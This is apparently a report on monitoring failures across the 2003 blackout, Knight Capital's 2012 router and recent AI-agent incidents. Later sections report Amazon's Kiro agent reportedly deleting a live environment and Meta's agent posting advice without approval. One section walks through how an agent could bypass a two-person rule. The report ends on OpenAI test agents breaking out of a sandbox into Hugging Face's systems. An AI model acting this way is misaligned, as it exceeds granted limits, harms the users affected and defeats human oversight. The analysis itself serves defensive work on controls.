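The Task Force sorted the causes into four groups: FirstEnergy's poor understanding of weaknesses in its own network, its inadequate situation awareness on the day, its failure to control tree growth, and weak support from the regional coordinators. Under situation awareness, it listed specific faults, such as the lack of a procedure for keeping operators informed about the state of their monitoring tools. This partly addresses Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint about using "situation awareness" as an explanation, since a company can correct a missing procedure.

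NERC counted something as a cause only if the blackout would not have happened without it, and the overgrown trees met this test. Three major lines failed within about half an hour in calm weather, which was extremely unlikely to happen by chance, and trees caused all three failures. FirstEnergy could have prevented this sequence by clearing the trees, even with its alarms frozen. Its five-year trimming cycle was common in the industry, so the problem went beyond one company's carelessness.

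The two investigations disagreed about how much communication inside the control room mattered. The Task Force considered the operators' failure to share information the main reason they were slow to piece the clues together. NERC thought this failure had added to the confusion, but that better communication would not have prevented the blackout. NERC's view is easier to defend for the period before 15:32, when the operators had few clues to share, than for the period after, when several people in the building each knew something worrying.

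FirstEnergy's president, Anthony Alexander, objected to the Task Force's interim findings, saying that events on one utility's system could not explain the outage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. He was partly right about how the blackout spread. Protective devices on many lines responded to heavy loads as if they were short circuits and disconnected lines that had no fault, which carried the failure well beyond Ohio. But the Task Force concluded that if the companies had followed the existing rules, the disturbance would either not have happened or have stayed within FirstEnergy's area.

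### Checking that the monitor is alive

FirstEnergy's system could alert operators to a failed line but not to a failure of the alarm program itself. A common solution is a "heartbeat", a regular signal that the program sends to a separate monitor, which warns the operators if the signal stops.

At 15:08, the diagnostics correctly showed that the alarm program was running, but the program was producing nothing. A heartbeat that confirms only that a program is running would have missed the fault too. A better check sends a harmless test event through the whole system and confirms that an alarm appears on the operator's screen. The check also needs to run on separate equipment, or one server failure could disable both it and the alarms.

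The Task Force also recommended that IT staff do nothing that affected monitoring tools without the operators' knowledge and consent. It called for displays covering a wide area of the grid, so that operators could see beyond their own network. A wall map at FirstEnergy might have revealed the lines that were out of service, if its data had not come from the failed servers.

NERC required everyone who ran or monitored the grid in real time to have at least five days of emergency training a year, with realistic simulations. The Task Force also wanted IT staff trained to understand what operators need when systems fail. It asked lawmakers to protect operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they shed load under approved guidelines. An operator who understands the danger may still hesitate to black out part of a city if they expect to be blamed.

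### From voluntary rules to mandatory standards

In 2003, NERC could not legally enforce its rules. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) traces proposals for mandatory standards back to draft bills of 1998 and describes how the blackout created the political pressure to pass them. Congress made the standards mandatory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) put NERC in charge of developing and enforcing them the following year.

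A specific rule about failed alarms took much longer. FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standards* (2016) accepted two standards that require grid operators and regional coordinators to have an "alarm process monitor", which notifies control room staff when the alarm system fails. Under the order's timetable, the standards were due to take effect in April 2018, more than 14 years after the blackout. They also require companies to show operators how reliable their data are. NERC had rated violations of the data-quality rules as medium risk, but FERC made it raise the rating to high, citing the findings on the 2003 blackout.

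NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) lists heartbeat monitors as one way to comply with the standard. The alarm monitor may be either a separate system or part of the system it checks, in which case both could fail together. Under TOP-010-1(i), a company can use operator logs, computer printouts or system specifications to prove that it has a monitor, although a specification is evidence only that monitoring formally exists.

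A separate standard requires companies to tell their coordinator and affected neighbours about any unplanned loss of monitoring that lasts 30 minutes or more. That would have helped in 2003 only if FirstEnergy had known its alarms had failed. Even then, half an hour is a long wait, because the Hanna-Juniper line failed 26 minutes after the Harding-Chamberlin line.

The evidence that all this has helped is encouraging but indirect. Mandatory standards did not end poor monitoring. After a large outage in Arizona and Southern California in 2011, investigators again told companies to make sure their real-time tools were adequate and working. NERC also analysed 521 incidents, nearly eight a month, in which companies lost some function of their control software between October 2013 and April 2019. Companies reported these voluntarily, so there may have been more. Most of that period came before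 the alarm rule took effect, so the figure is weak evidence of whether the rule works.

NERC's *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges* (2025) reports that transmission outages have become shorter and less severe and that the system recovers from them faster. The American Public Power Association (2026) relayed NERC's finding that the grid remained reliable in 2025, although new risks were reducing the margin for error. These improvements cover the whole grid, and better tree clearance, training and protective equipment could all have contributed. To judge the alarm rule itself, NERC would need to compare how long operators took to notice alarm failures before and after April 2018.

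## Knight Capital's order router in 2012

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, traded hundreds of millions of shares that no customer had asked for. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460 million. Unlike FirstEnergy's operators, who had worked through most of their crisis without alarms, Knight's staff had warnings in their inboxes almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Some of them knew within minutes of the opening that something was badly wrong.

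The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case brought by the American stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

### What an order router does

Knight traded both for itself and for customers, including other brokers, and accounted for about a tenth of all trading in shares listed on American exchanges. It sent some of its orders to market through an automatic router called SMARS, which handled about 1% of American share trading.

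American shares trade on many exchanges and private venues at once, and a single venue may not have enough shares on offer to fill an order. A router divides the order among venues. Suppose a customer places an order to buy 1,000 shares, called the "parent order". The router might send one "child order" for 400 shares to one exchange and another for 300 shares to a second. If both are filled, the router still needs 300 shares, so it sends another child order elsewhere. All this can happen in thousandths of a second.

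The router therefore has to keep a running total and stop when it reaches 1,000. If it fails to keep that total, it may go on buying shares for an order that has already been filled.

### How unused code came back into use

SMARS contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop the router sending child orders once the parent order had been filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The change broke Power Peg, but this caused no trouble for seven years because nobody used it.

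In 2012, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was preparing to launch a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that the flag would switch on the new code instead.

Knight began installing the new code on SMARS's eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required anyone to. Installing software in stages can expose a mistake before it spreads, but the flagged orders that could have exposed this one would not arrive until the exchange's programme started on 1 August.

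Seven servers handled the orders correctly when they arrived. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent child orders to the market. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending them after it had filled each parent order. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

### The morning of 1 August

At about 8:01, as SMARS processed some customers' orders for pre-market trading, an internal system began sending automatic emails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight employees received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on them. The pre-market orders were separate from the 212 that caused the losses, but the emails resulted from the same installation mistake.

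When the market opened, the eighth server began flooding it with child orders. Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one of the firm's internal accounts. Within minutes, Knight employees and NYSE officials sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers, according to Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), reported that the exchange first called at about 9:35, that Knight's traders and supervisors had trouble finding the fault, and that the exchange called several times before deciding to shut Knight off. Much of this comes from unnamed people, but the exchange's chief executive also said publicly that it had contacted Knight within minutes.

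Knight relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the cause while SMARS went on trading. They went through eight sets of software before they found it, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software*. In one attempted repair, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a natural response to a failure on the day of an upgrade. Orders were still arriving with the flag, which switched on Power Peg on any server without the new code, so the fault spread from one server to all eight.

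Knight's trading was heavy enough to show up in the exchange's total volume. The New York Times (Silver-Greenberg et al.) compared volume that morning with the average for the previous seven days. It was 12% above average in the first minute and 116% above in the third. The gap peaked at 9:58, when volume was six times greater than average, and had nearly closed by 10:15. The SEC does not say when the failed repair took place, so it is unclear how much the repair contributed to the peak.

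By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy. The exchange cancelled only trades at least 30% away from the price at the start of trading, which applied to six of the 140 stocks it reviewed. Knight therefore had to close almost all of these positions at a loss. Five days later, a group of investors rescued the firm with $400 million and took a majority stake.

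### What each minute cost

The SEC's totals give these averages over the 45 minutes:

| | Total | Per minute | Per second | In five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executions (completed trades) | 4 million | 89,000 | 1,480 | 444,000 |
| Shares traded | 397 million | 8.8 million | 147,000 | 44 million |
| Unwanted positions | $6.65 billion | $148 million | $2.5 million | $739 million |
| Loss | $460 million | $10.2 million | $170,000 | $51 million |

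On average, each of the 212 customer orders led to nearly 19,000 executions.

If somebody at Knight had stopped the router after five minutes, the firm would have lost about $51 million at the average rate. The real figure would probably have been lower, because trading started slowly and the failed repair had not yet made things worse. The loss also depended on the prices Knight got when it sold the shares, so it did not rise evenly over time. To stop the router within five minutes, somebody would have had to act as soon as the exchange first called, at about 9:35.

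The SEC had foreseen the problem in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which describes a hypothetical faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people took two minutes to detect the fault, the program would already have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

### Where the response broke down

The emails completed the first two of the five steps, since a system recorded the error and delivered the message. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Reading one might not have helped much, because "Power Peg disabled" could easily have sounded like good news to anyone who remembered that Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier. A useful alert would have warned staff that one server was running the wrong code and would start handling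 customers' orders at 9:30.

The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses if it had made the emails part of its monitoring. The first email arrived 89 minutes before the market opened, which should have been more than enough time to check eight servers, provided that someone recognised what the message meant.

After the market opened, senior staff were looking at PMON, a display that showed the firm's positions after trades had gone through. The position was building up in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily put several kinds of trade, including those its systems could not match to a customer's order. Staff could see the account growing (perception, in Endsley's terms) but could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from (comprehension).

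PMON also did not show the 33 Account's $2 million limit, so anyone watching had to know it already. It sent no automatic alerts, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy, which was when people most needed them.

Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Staff tried to find the cause first, although they could have stopped trading without knowing it. A written rule could have required them to disconnect the router if a large position appeared that nobody could explain within a minute, and to investigate afterwards. This would have limited the loss even with the same emails and display. A clearer display without a rule would have helped less, because staff would still have had to decide whether to interrupt customers' trading.

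### Which controls need someone to be aware

Checking the installation requires an attentive person, but that person can do it days before any money is at risk. The SEC thought a second technician could have spotted the missed server. Software could also have compared the code on all eight servers, which would avoid two reviewers each being less careful because they rely on the other.

A control inside the router could compare the orders leaving it with the orders entering it. For each parent order, it would apply this rule before sending another child order:

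**shares already traded + shares in open child orders + shares in the next child order ≤ shares in the parent order**

In the earlier example, once the router had bought 1,000 shares, the control would block the next child order for breaking the rule, even if nobody knew that Power Peg existed. The control would have to keep its own count, because a check that relied on Power Peg's missing counter would also have failed.

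A capital limit restricts the total risk a firm takes on. Knight had limits for some trading groups, but they didn't count orders still waiting to trade, and no firm-wide limit automatically blocked new orders. At the average rate that morning, the unwanted positions grew by $2 million, the 33 Account's entire limit, in less than a second. A firm-wide limit would have to be much higher to leave room for normal business. If it had left room for another $100 million (an invented figure), the unwanted positions would have reached it in about 41 seconds. Knight would then have lost about $7 million, assuming the loss was proportional to the size of the positions.

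Knight had one price control, which kept the limit price on a parent order within 9.5% of the best price in the market. It did not cover the 212 orders because customers had sent them before the market opened, for the opening auction. Even if it had covered them, it would not have stopped the router from repeating an order at a reasonable price.

A kill switch blocks a firm's new orders and cancels its unfilled ones. A person can activate it, or it can activate automatically when trading passes a set limit. It cannot reverse completed trades, so a firm that uses it late still has to deal with whatever it has bought.

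Exchanges also have circuit breakers, which restrict or pause trading when prices move too far too quickly. The American system for individual shares, Limit Up-Limit Down, keeps trades within a band around the recent price and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. Circuit breakers are a poor way to catch a faulty router, because a firm can lose a great deal by repeatedly buying at a slightly high price and selling at a slightly low one without moving the price enough to trigger a pause. Knight traded in 154 stocks, and the SEC counted 37 in which the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half the trading.

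| Control | When it acts | Does anyone need to be aware of the fault at that moment? |
|---|---|---|
| Second check of the installation | Before trading starts | Yes, but with time to look |
| Comparison with the parent order | Before each child order leaves | No |
| Capital limit | Before an order leaves | No, but people must have set a sensible limit |
| Manual kill switch | When somebody uses it | Yes |
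| Automatic kill switch | When trading passes a set limit | No |
| Exchange circuit breaker | When a price moves too far | No |

The automatic controls still depend on people, who have to decide beforehand what counts as too much and then test that the controls work.

### The market access rule

American law already required several of these controls. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. One of its aims was to end "naked access", in which brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange without checks.

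The rule requires brokers with direct access to the market to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have a price or size that looks wrong, or seem to be duplicates. The SEC concluded that the financial controls had to be automatic and work before an order reached the market. Brokers must also control these checks themselves, immediately send reports of completed trades to the staff who monitor trading, and review the whole system at least once a year. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

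The SEC insisted that firms count orders towards their limits as they went out, though some firms wanted to count only completed trades. Its reason was that a fast system can take on a great deal of risk before the trades are confirmed. Because some strategies involve sending many orders and completing only a few, the SEC let firms discount open orders if they had a sound model of how many would be completed. A firm that usually completes a tenth of its orders, for example, might count $10 million of open orders as $1 million of risk.

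Before the deadline, Knight's staff assessed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. They mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, and did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Employees disagreed about whether some of the later reviews required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate saying that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, which was not the certification the rule required. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake and that the chief executive believed the controls complied.

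Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system responsible but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. The rule had been in force for a year when the router failed, so the case is better evidence of poor compliance than of a gap in the law.

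### The cost of stopping by mistake

Knight's failure makes a strong case for automatic kill switches, but a firm that stops trading without good reason also does harm. Knight was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that others can trade. Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012) explained that market makers generally have to stay in the market unless there is a major error. Other high-speed traders can switch off when something looks odd.

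Two months after the incident, the SEC brought exchanges and brokers together to discuss what to do. BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* (2012) described general support for kill switches, but also concern that they could be set off too easily. Lou Steinberg, chief technology officer of the broker TD Ameritrade, wanted people to talk first in some cases, because automatically cutting off a large broker could destabilise the market. According to SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, participants also asked for several layers of limits, with time to explain unusual trading before a switch went off. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, asked whether a simpler and blunter tool might work better.

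A conversation is useful when a broker can quickly explain a burst of orders. Knight's staff could not explain theirs, and at the average rate of loss, each minute of discussion would have cost the firm another $10 million. Pausing trading while people talk would be safer, at least when the broker has no immediate explanation.

Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, objected that a kill switch might stop all of a firm's trading when only one part was at fault, as IEEE Spectrum's *“Knuckleheads” in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims* reported. This is a good argument for narrower switches. Disconnecting SMARS, which handled about a tenth of Knight's trading, would have left most of the business running.

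The harm from false stops also depends on how easily errors can be distinguished from legitimate orders. A router should almost never buy more than the customer ordered, so a check against the parent order should rarely interrupt good trades. Duplicates are harder to identify as errors because a customer may want to place the same order twice. During consultation on the market access rule, one firm warned that rejecting such orders would put clients at a disadvantage. Unusual volume is even weaker evidence of an error, since important news can also cause it.

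Stopping early makes financial sense for the firm. If a false stop cost $500,000 (an invented figure), stopping a failure like Knight's five minutes sooner would save about $51 million, enough to pay for roughly 100 false stops. This leaves out the cost to customers who cannot trade during a false stop, but also the cost to investors who got bad prices because of Knight's orders.

### Automated and AI trading in 2025 and 2026

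ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, expects firms to have "hard blocks", which a trader cannot override and which work even if nobody is aware of the problem. It also strongly recommends "soft blocks" with lower limits. These depend on the trader's awareness, because they give a warning and let the order through only if the trader confirms it.

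Traders who confirm soft blocks all day may develop the approval fatigue described earlier. FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, recommends some protection against this in its *Market Access Rule*: written steps for handling a blocked order, a recorded reason for releasing it and a supervisor's separate review of those reasons. The review comes too late to stop a bad order, but it could reveal that traders are releasing orders without thinking.

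ESMA also addresses failures like Knight's. It tells firms to check the combined size of child orders against the parent order to prevent loops. The EU's technical rules and Britain's version of them also require firms to have a kill switch that can immediately withdraw unexecuted orders.

Compliance has improved since 2012 but remains uneven. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms in Britain and found that all of them had adequate pre-trade checks. Many stopped a bad order before it left the firm's own system, but compliance staff at some firms poorly understood how the controls worked. In the United States, FINRA still finds brokers that set unreasonable limits, exclude certain order types from their checks or lack procedures for reversing temporary limit increases.

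Regulators mostly apply these same rules to trading that uses AI. ESMA notes that the EU's AI Act does not currently treat AI trading as high-risk, but it expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their trading decisions. It also warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. Ruppert reports in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that brokers in the United States are beginning to explore AI agents, including some that devise strategies and carry out trades, and says that FINRA's existing rules still apply. FINRA's 2026 oversight report also discusses logging AI prompts and outputs and having people check the results regularly, according to Debevoise's summary, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

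Ordinary investors can now use trading agents too. The broker Robinhood launched agent trading for shares in May 2026, and several competitors introduced similar products that year. Robinhood says it does not control, supervise or audit the agents that customers connect, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?*. In June, seven members of Congress asked the SEC how it planned to police this kind of trading.

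Robinhood sends customers a notification for every trade and keeps the agent's money in a separate account, which limits how much the agent can spend. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, lets customers cap both the total amount and the size of each trade. Robinhood's notifications share some weaknesses with Knight's emails, since customers may stop reading them and they may arrive after the agent has made the trade. Finder's *What happens to your money* describes an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde that tried to send a stranger a small cryptocurrency tip in February 2026 and instead sent its entire holdings, worth about a quarter of a million dollars. A low enough cap on each transfer would have blocked the payment even if nobody had been watching.

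## AI agents with unexpected access at Amazon and Meta, 2025 and 2026

Unlike Knight's router, which could do little except send orders, an AI agent can do anything its permissions allow, and its supervisor may not know everything they allow. At Amazon in December 2025 and at Meta in March 2026, agents did things their users apparently had not expected. The public accounts rely on unnamed employees, internal documents that reporters saw and the companies' own statements, so the evidence is much thinner than for FirstEnergy or Knight.

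### What happened

Kiro is a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. In mid-December, AWS engineers let Kiro change a system that customers used. Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, software and settings that the system ran on. The resulting interruption reportedly lasted 13 hours. Four people gave this account to the Financial Times, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

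In its reply to the newspaper, Amazon confirmed only a "brief" interruption to one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions. Customers use Cost Explorer to track their AWS spending, and Amazon said that none had contacted it about the problem. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything. Amazon rejected the newspaper's claim that a second incident, involving another of its coding tools, had affected AWS.

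At Meta, an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that another employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, according to internal messages and an incident report that The Information saw. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reported that for almost two hours, staff could see company and user data they weren't authorised to view. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gave the time as over two hours.

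Meta confirmed the incident, which it had given its second-highest severity rating. It said that nobody had misused user data and that it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

| | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| What the supervisor apparently believed | Kiro had narrower permissions | Only the engineer would see the agent's answer |
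| What the agent could do | Delete a live environment, reportedly | Post on a forum that other staff used |
| Who took the harmful step | Kiro, reportedly | An employee who followed the advice |
| Who discovered the difference | Amazon did not say in its reply | The Verge does not identify anyone |

The beliefs in the table are partly inferences. Amazon said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, but the engineer, a manager or a security team could have been the one who expected less. The table is also missing discoverers, which leaves it unclear whether monitoring limited the harm at Meta. It did if an alarm exposed the open data, but not if an employee came across the data by chance.

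### How an agent gets past a two-person rule

According to The Decoder, AWS normally required a second person to approve changes like those Kiro made, but the engineers in this case did not need that approval. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people using them and gave the tools the same permissions.

A two-person rule protects a system only if software enforces it on every route into that system. Suppose a company's release software installs a change only after a second engineer has approved it. A few engineers also hold an emergency role that lets them change the live system directly. Everyone understands that the role is for emergencies, but no software enforces this. An agent could then bypass the rule as follows:

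1. An engineer starts the agent on a computer where the emergency role is active.
2. The agent uses the engineer's credentials, the digital keys that prove who is making a request.
3. It selects deletion as the quickest repair and sends the command straight to the live system.
4. The live system checks whether the role may delete environments. It may, so the system carries out the command.

The command never passes through the release software, so nobody can refuse it. The log may also show only the engineer's name, which makes it hard to tell afterwards who or what deleted the environment. Amazon's reply did not describe the route Kiro took, so this example shows only how such a failure could happen.

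The engineer could believe that the two-person rule was still in force, because it had always applied to changes made through the release software. The first sign of trouble would be in the access settings, perhaps weeks before the agent started work. In terms of the five steps, the system had recorded the sign but not delivered it to the engineer. Once the agent started, there might be almost no time left, since an agent can send thousands of requests in seconds.

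### Could any tool have caused the outage?

Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person making the change by hand. This is right about the permissions, because a person with that role could have deleted the environment, and a narrower role would have stopped both the person and Kiro. The outage would not have happened without the misconfigured role, so the role meets NERC's test for a cause.

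If the Financial Times account is correct, Kiro's choice probably passes it too, because an engineer who can delete a live system will rarely want to. AWS makes a similar point in a guide to controlling agents' access, which explains that developers often have broad permissions because their judgement serves as a safeguard. An agent with the same permissions works without that judgement and much faster. It might, for example, mistake production data (the data that a live service depends on) for temporary files and delete it. A role that is reasonably safe for an experienced engineer can therefore be too broad for an agent.

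Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action, but the product's manual describes a weaker protection. Its *Privacy and security* page, dated August 2026, says that Kiro asks before running commands but by default applies changes to files immediately. Users can also list commands that Kiro may run without asking. Kiro checks only how a command begins, so an engineer who trusts everything starting with "npm", a common tool for installing software, would also allow a command that starts with npm and then deletes a folder.

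The page dates from eight months after the incident, so it does not show how the engineers had set Kiro up in December. But even if Kiro had needed approval for every command, that approval would have come only from the engineer who started the job, and the rule required approval from two people.

The Decoder objected that Amazon's new safeguards fit poorly with its claim of simple user error. This objection is weak, because a second reviewer can catch human mistakes as well as an agent's. A stronger objection is that Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but published no figures in its reply to support this. It would need to compare the rate of harmful changes by agents with the rate for people with the same permissions.

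Engadget reported that Amazon's leaders had also set a goal of 80% weekly use of the tool among engineers and were tracking adoption. Such a target gives people a reason to hand an agent jobs they might otherwise do themselves. By November 2026, Amazon had revised its software engineering guidelines to stress results for customers over the amount of AI engineers use, according to *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026).

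### What the employee at Meta could have known

Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, told The Verge that the agent had done nothing except answer a question. Clayton said the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had known better or made other checks.

Clayton said the employee knew the agent was a bot, citing a disclaimer in the footer and the employee's own reply in the thread. But a disclaimer does not help anyone judge whether the advice is correct or which data a change will expose. The employee might also have assumed that the colleague who ran the agent had read the answer before it was posted, which would have happened if the agent had waited for approval.

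Distrust of AI also does not reliably lead people to check its work. In a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, cited by TechTarget, 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. Although SonarSource sells software that checks code, and following advice is not quite the same as accepting code, the gap between the two figures is large.

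Amazon had a similar problem that same month. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that four serious incidents hit its shopping website in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. In a second public reply, Amazon said that only one of the incidents it reviewed had involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. If the tool had linked to the wiki page and shown when it was last edited, the engineer would have had a better chance of spotting the problem.

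Meta would probably have benefited most from adding a preview of the change's effects. Before changing who can see a set of data, the software could display a message such as "This will give 6,000 more employees access to customer records" (an invented figure). The employee could understand that message without knowing whether the technical advice was sound. A preview would also let employees catch bad advice from a human colleague, which addresses Clayton's point that a person could have posted the same thing.

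### Limiting what an agent can reach

A company that gives each agent a separate identity can apply different rules to the agent and its user. AWS recommends creating agent roles that are narrower than the equivalent human roles. According to another AWS post, the company also runs servers that connect agents to its cloud services and label the requests that pass through them. A company could use these labels to block agents from deleting live environments while still letting engineers do so. Meta could have given the agent a separate identity with permission to read the forum but not to post on it.

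Agents that send commands directly, without going through those servers, do not get these labels. Somebody also has to create and maintain the extra roles, and engineers in a hurry may keep using their own. AWS suggests that security teams set a limit on each agent role's permissions that developers cannot exceed.

A company can narrow the permissions further for each task:

**what the agent can do = what its role allows ∩ what the task allows**

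The symbol ∩ means the overlap between the two. If the role allows an agent to read, change and delete billing data, but the task allows it only to read, the agent can only read. Permissions can also expire, and in AWS's sample code they last for an hour. This prevents forgotten access from staying open for months. Narrow permissions matter more than short-lived ones, though, because an agent can do a great deal of damage in an hour.

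Jobs stall when an agent with limited permissions needs one that nobody foresaw. After several stalled jobs, an engineer has good reason to grant too many permissions the next time. This will be harder to manage with products such as Kiro Crew, which AWS released in August 2026. It runs several agents without active supervision on work such as investigating incidents and migrating systems, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026). Nobody may be there to notice a stalled job or to stop an agent whose permissions are too broad.

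An access inventory lists each agent, its owner, the systems it can reach, what it can do there and when its permissions expire. AWS recommends regular audits because developers often add permissions as agents take on new work and do not remove the old ones. An audit before December might have revealed that the role was broader than expected, but only if someone had recorded what access it was expected to have.

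An inventory is still only formal monitoring. To make the engineer aware of the danger, Kiro could have warned at the start of the job that it was able to delete the live Cost Explorer environment. Inventories also take staff time, soon go out of date and can miss indirect routes. Meta's agent, for example, exposed the data without taking any technical action itself. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output".

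Agents at companies other than Amazon have probably also had more access than people expected. In a SailPoint survey cited by ITPro, 39% of respondents said agents had accessed systems without authorisation. SailPoint sells software for managing access, so it has an interest in finding such problems.

### Adding a second person

After the December incident, AWS required peer review for access to production. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. If an agent has its own identity and the rule only requires two different identities, an engineer could approve a change their own agent proposed. The approval should come from someone other than the agent's user.

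Approving an agent's access is also different from approving its actions. A colleague who grants an agent two hours of access to a live system has not seen the command the agent later uses to delete it. If a rule required approval for each deletion, the reviewer could judge that specific deletion.

If an agent makes 30 changes a day to live systems and each review takes ten minutes (both invented figures), somebody will spend five hours a day reviewing them. At that rate approval fatigue is likely, and the paired searches in Wolfe's experiments give little reason to expect a second person to catch rare faults. It would be better to use a second person only for changes that are hard to undo.

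In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that, under a stricter rule for Amazon's shopping website, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes (cited in Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false.

Other reports suggest that Amazon did tighten its reviews. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote to staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the shop, according to internal documents that CNBC obtained and Roytburg describes. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for a meeting about the outages, and only the earlier one listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical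 systems, in which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before installing it.

A rule based on how critical a system is would be easier to enforce than one based on whether AI helped with the change. The engineer who followed the outdated wiki advice used no AI-written code, and might reasonably have thought that a rule about AI-assisted changes did not apply. Under the reported reset, a change to one of the 335 systems would have needed two reviews regardless of how the engineer arrived at it.

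Senior sign-off would also add work for the people with the least time. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, and many of those who lost their jobs in the first round were middle managers. James Andersen, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that pressure to deliver faster led some of his clients' developers to give AI too much latitude. Waiting for sign-off would add to that pressure unless managers allowed more time for the work.

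Amazon's two public replies contain no figures on whether its safeguards have reduced harmful changes. The March outages came after AWS had introduced peer review, but they affected Amazon's retail business, not AWS, so they do not show whether peer review works there. Permission limits are easier to test than reviewers. A company can build a dummy environment, tell an agent to delete it and see whether the limits block the command. It could test its reviewers by mixing a few harmful changes into their normal queue and counting how many they approve.

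## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Amazon and Meta did not make clear who first noticed that their agents had gone too far, but OpenAI has published much more. Its staff saw signs of the agents' behaviour three times before the break-in, the first more than six weeks earlier. Each time, the tests either continued or soon restarted.

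The main source is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, which includes a table of events timed to the minute in UTC. OpenAI was describing its own failure while under investigation. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that week. OpenAI therefore had reason to choose its words carefully, though it did admit several things that reflect badly on it.

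### The test and the shared server

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. To measure the models' full capabilities, the company switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. It relied instead on isolating each agent in a sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to have no contact with the internet or with agents on other tasks.

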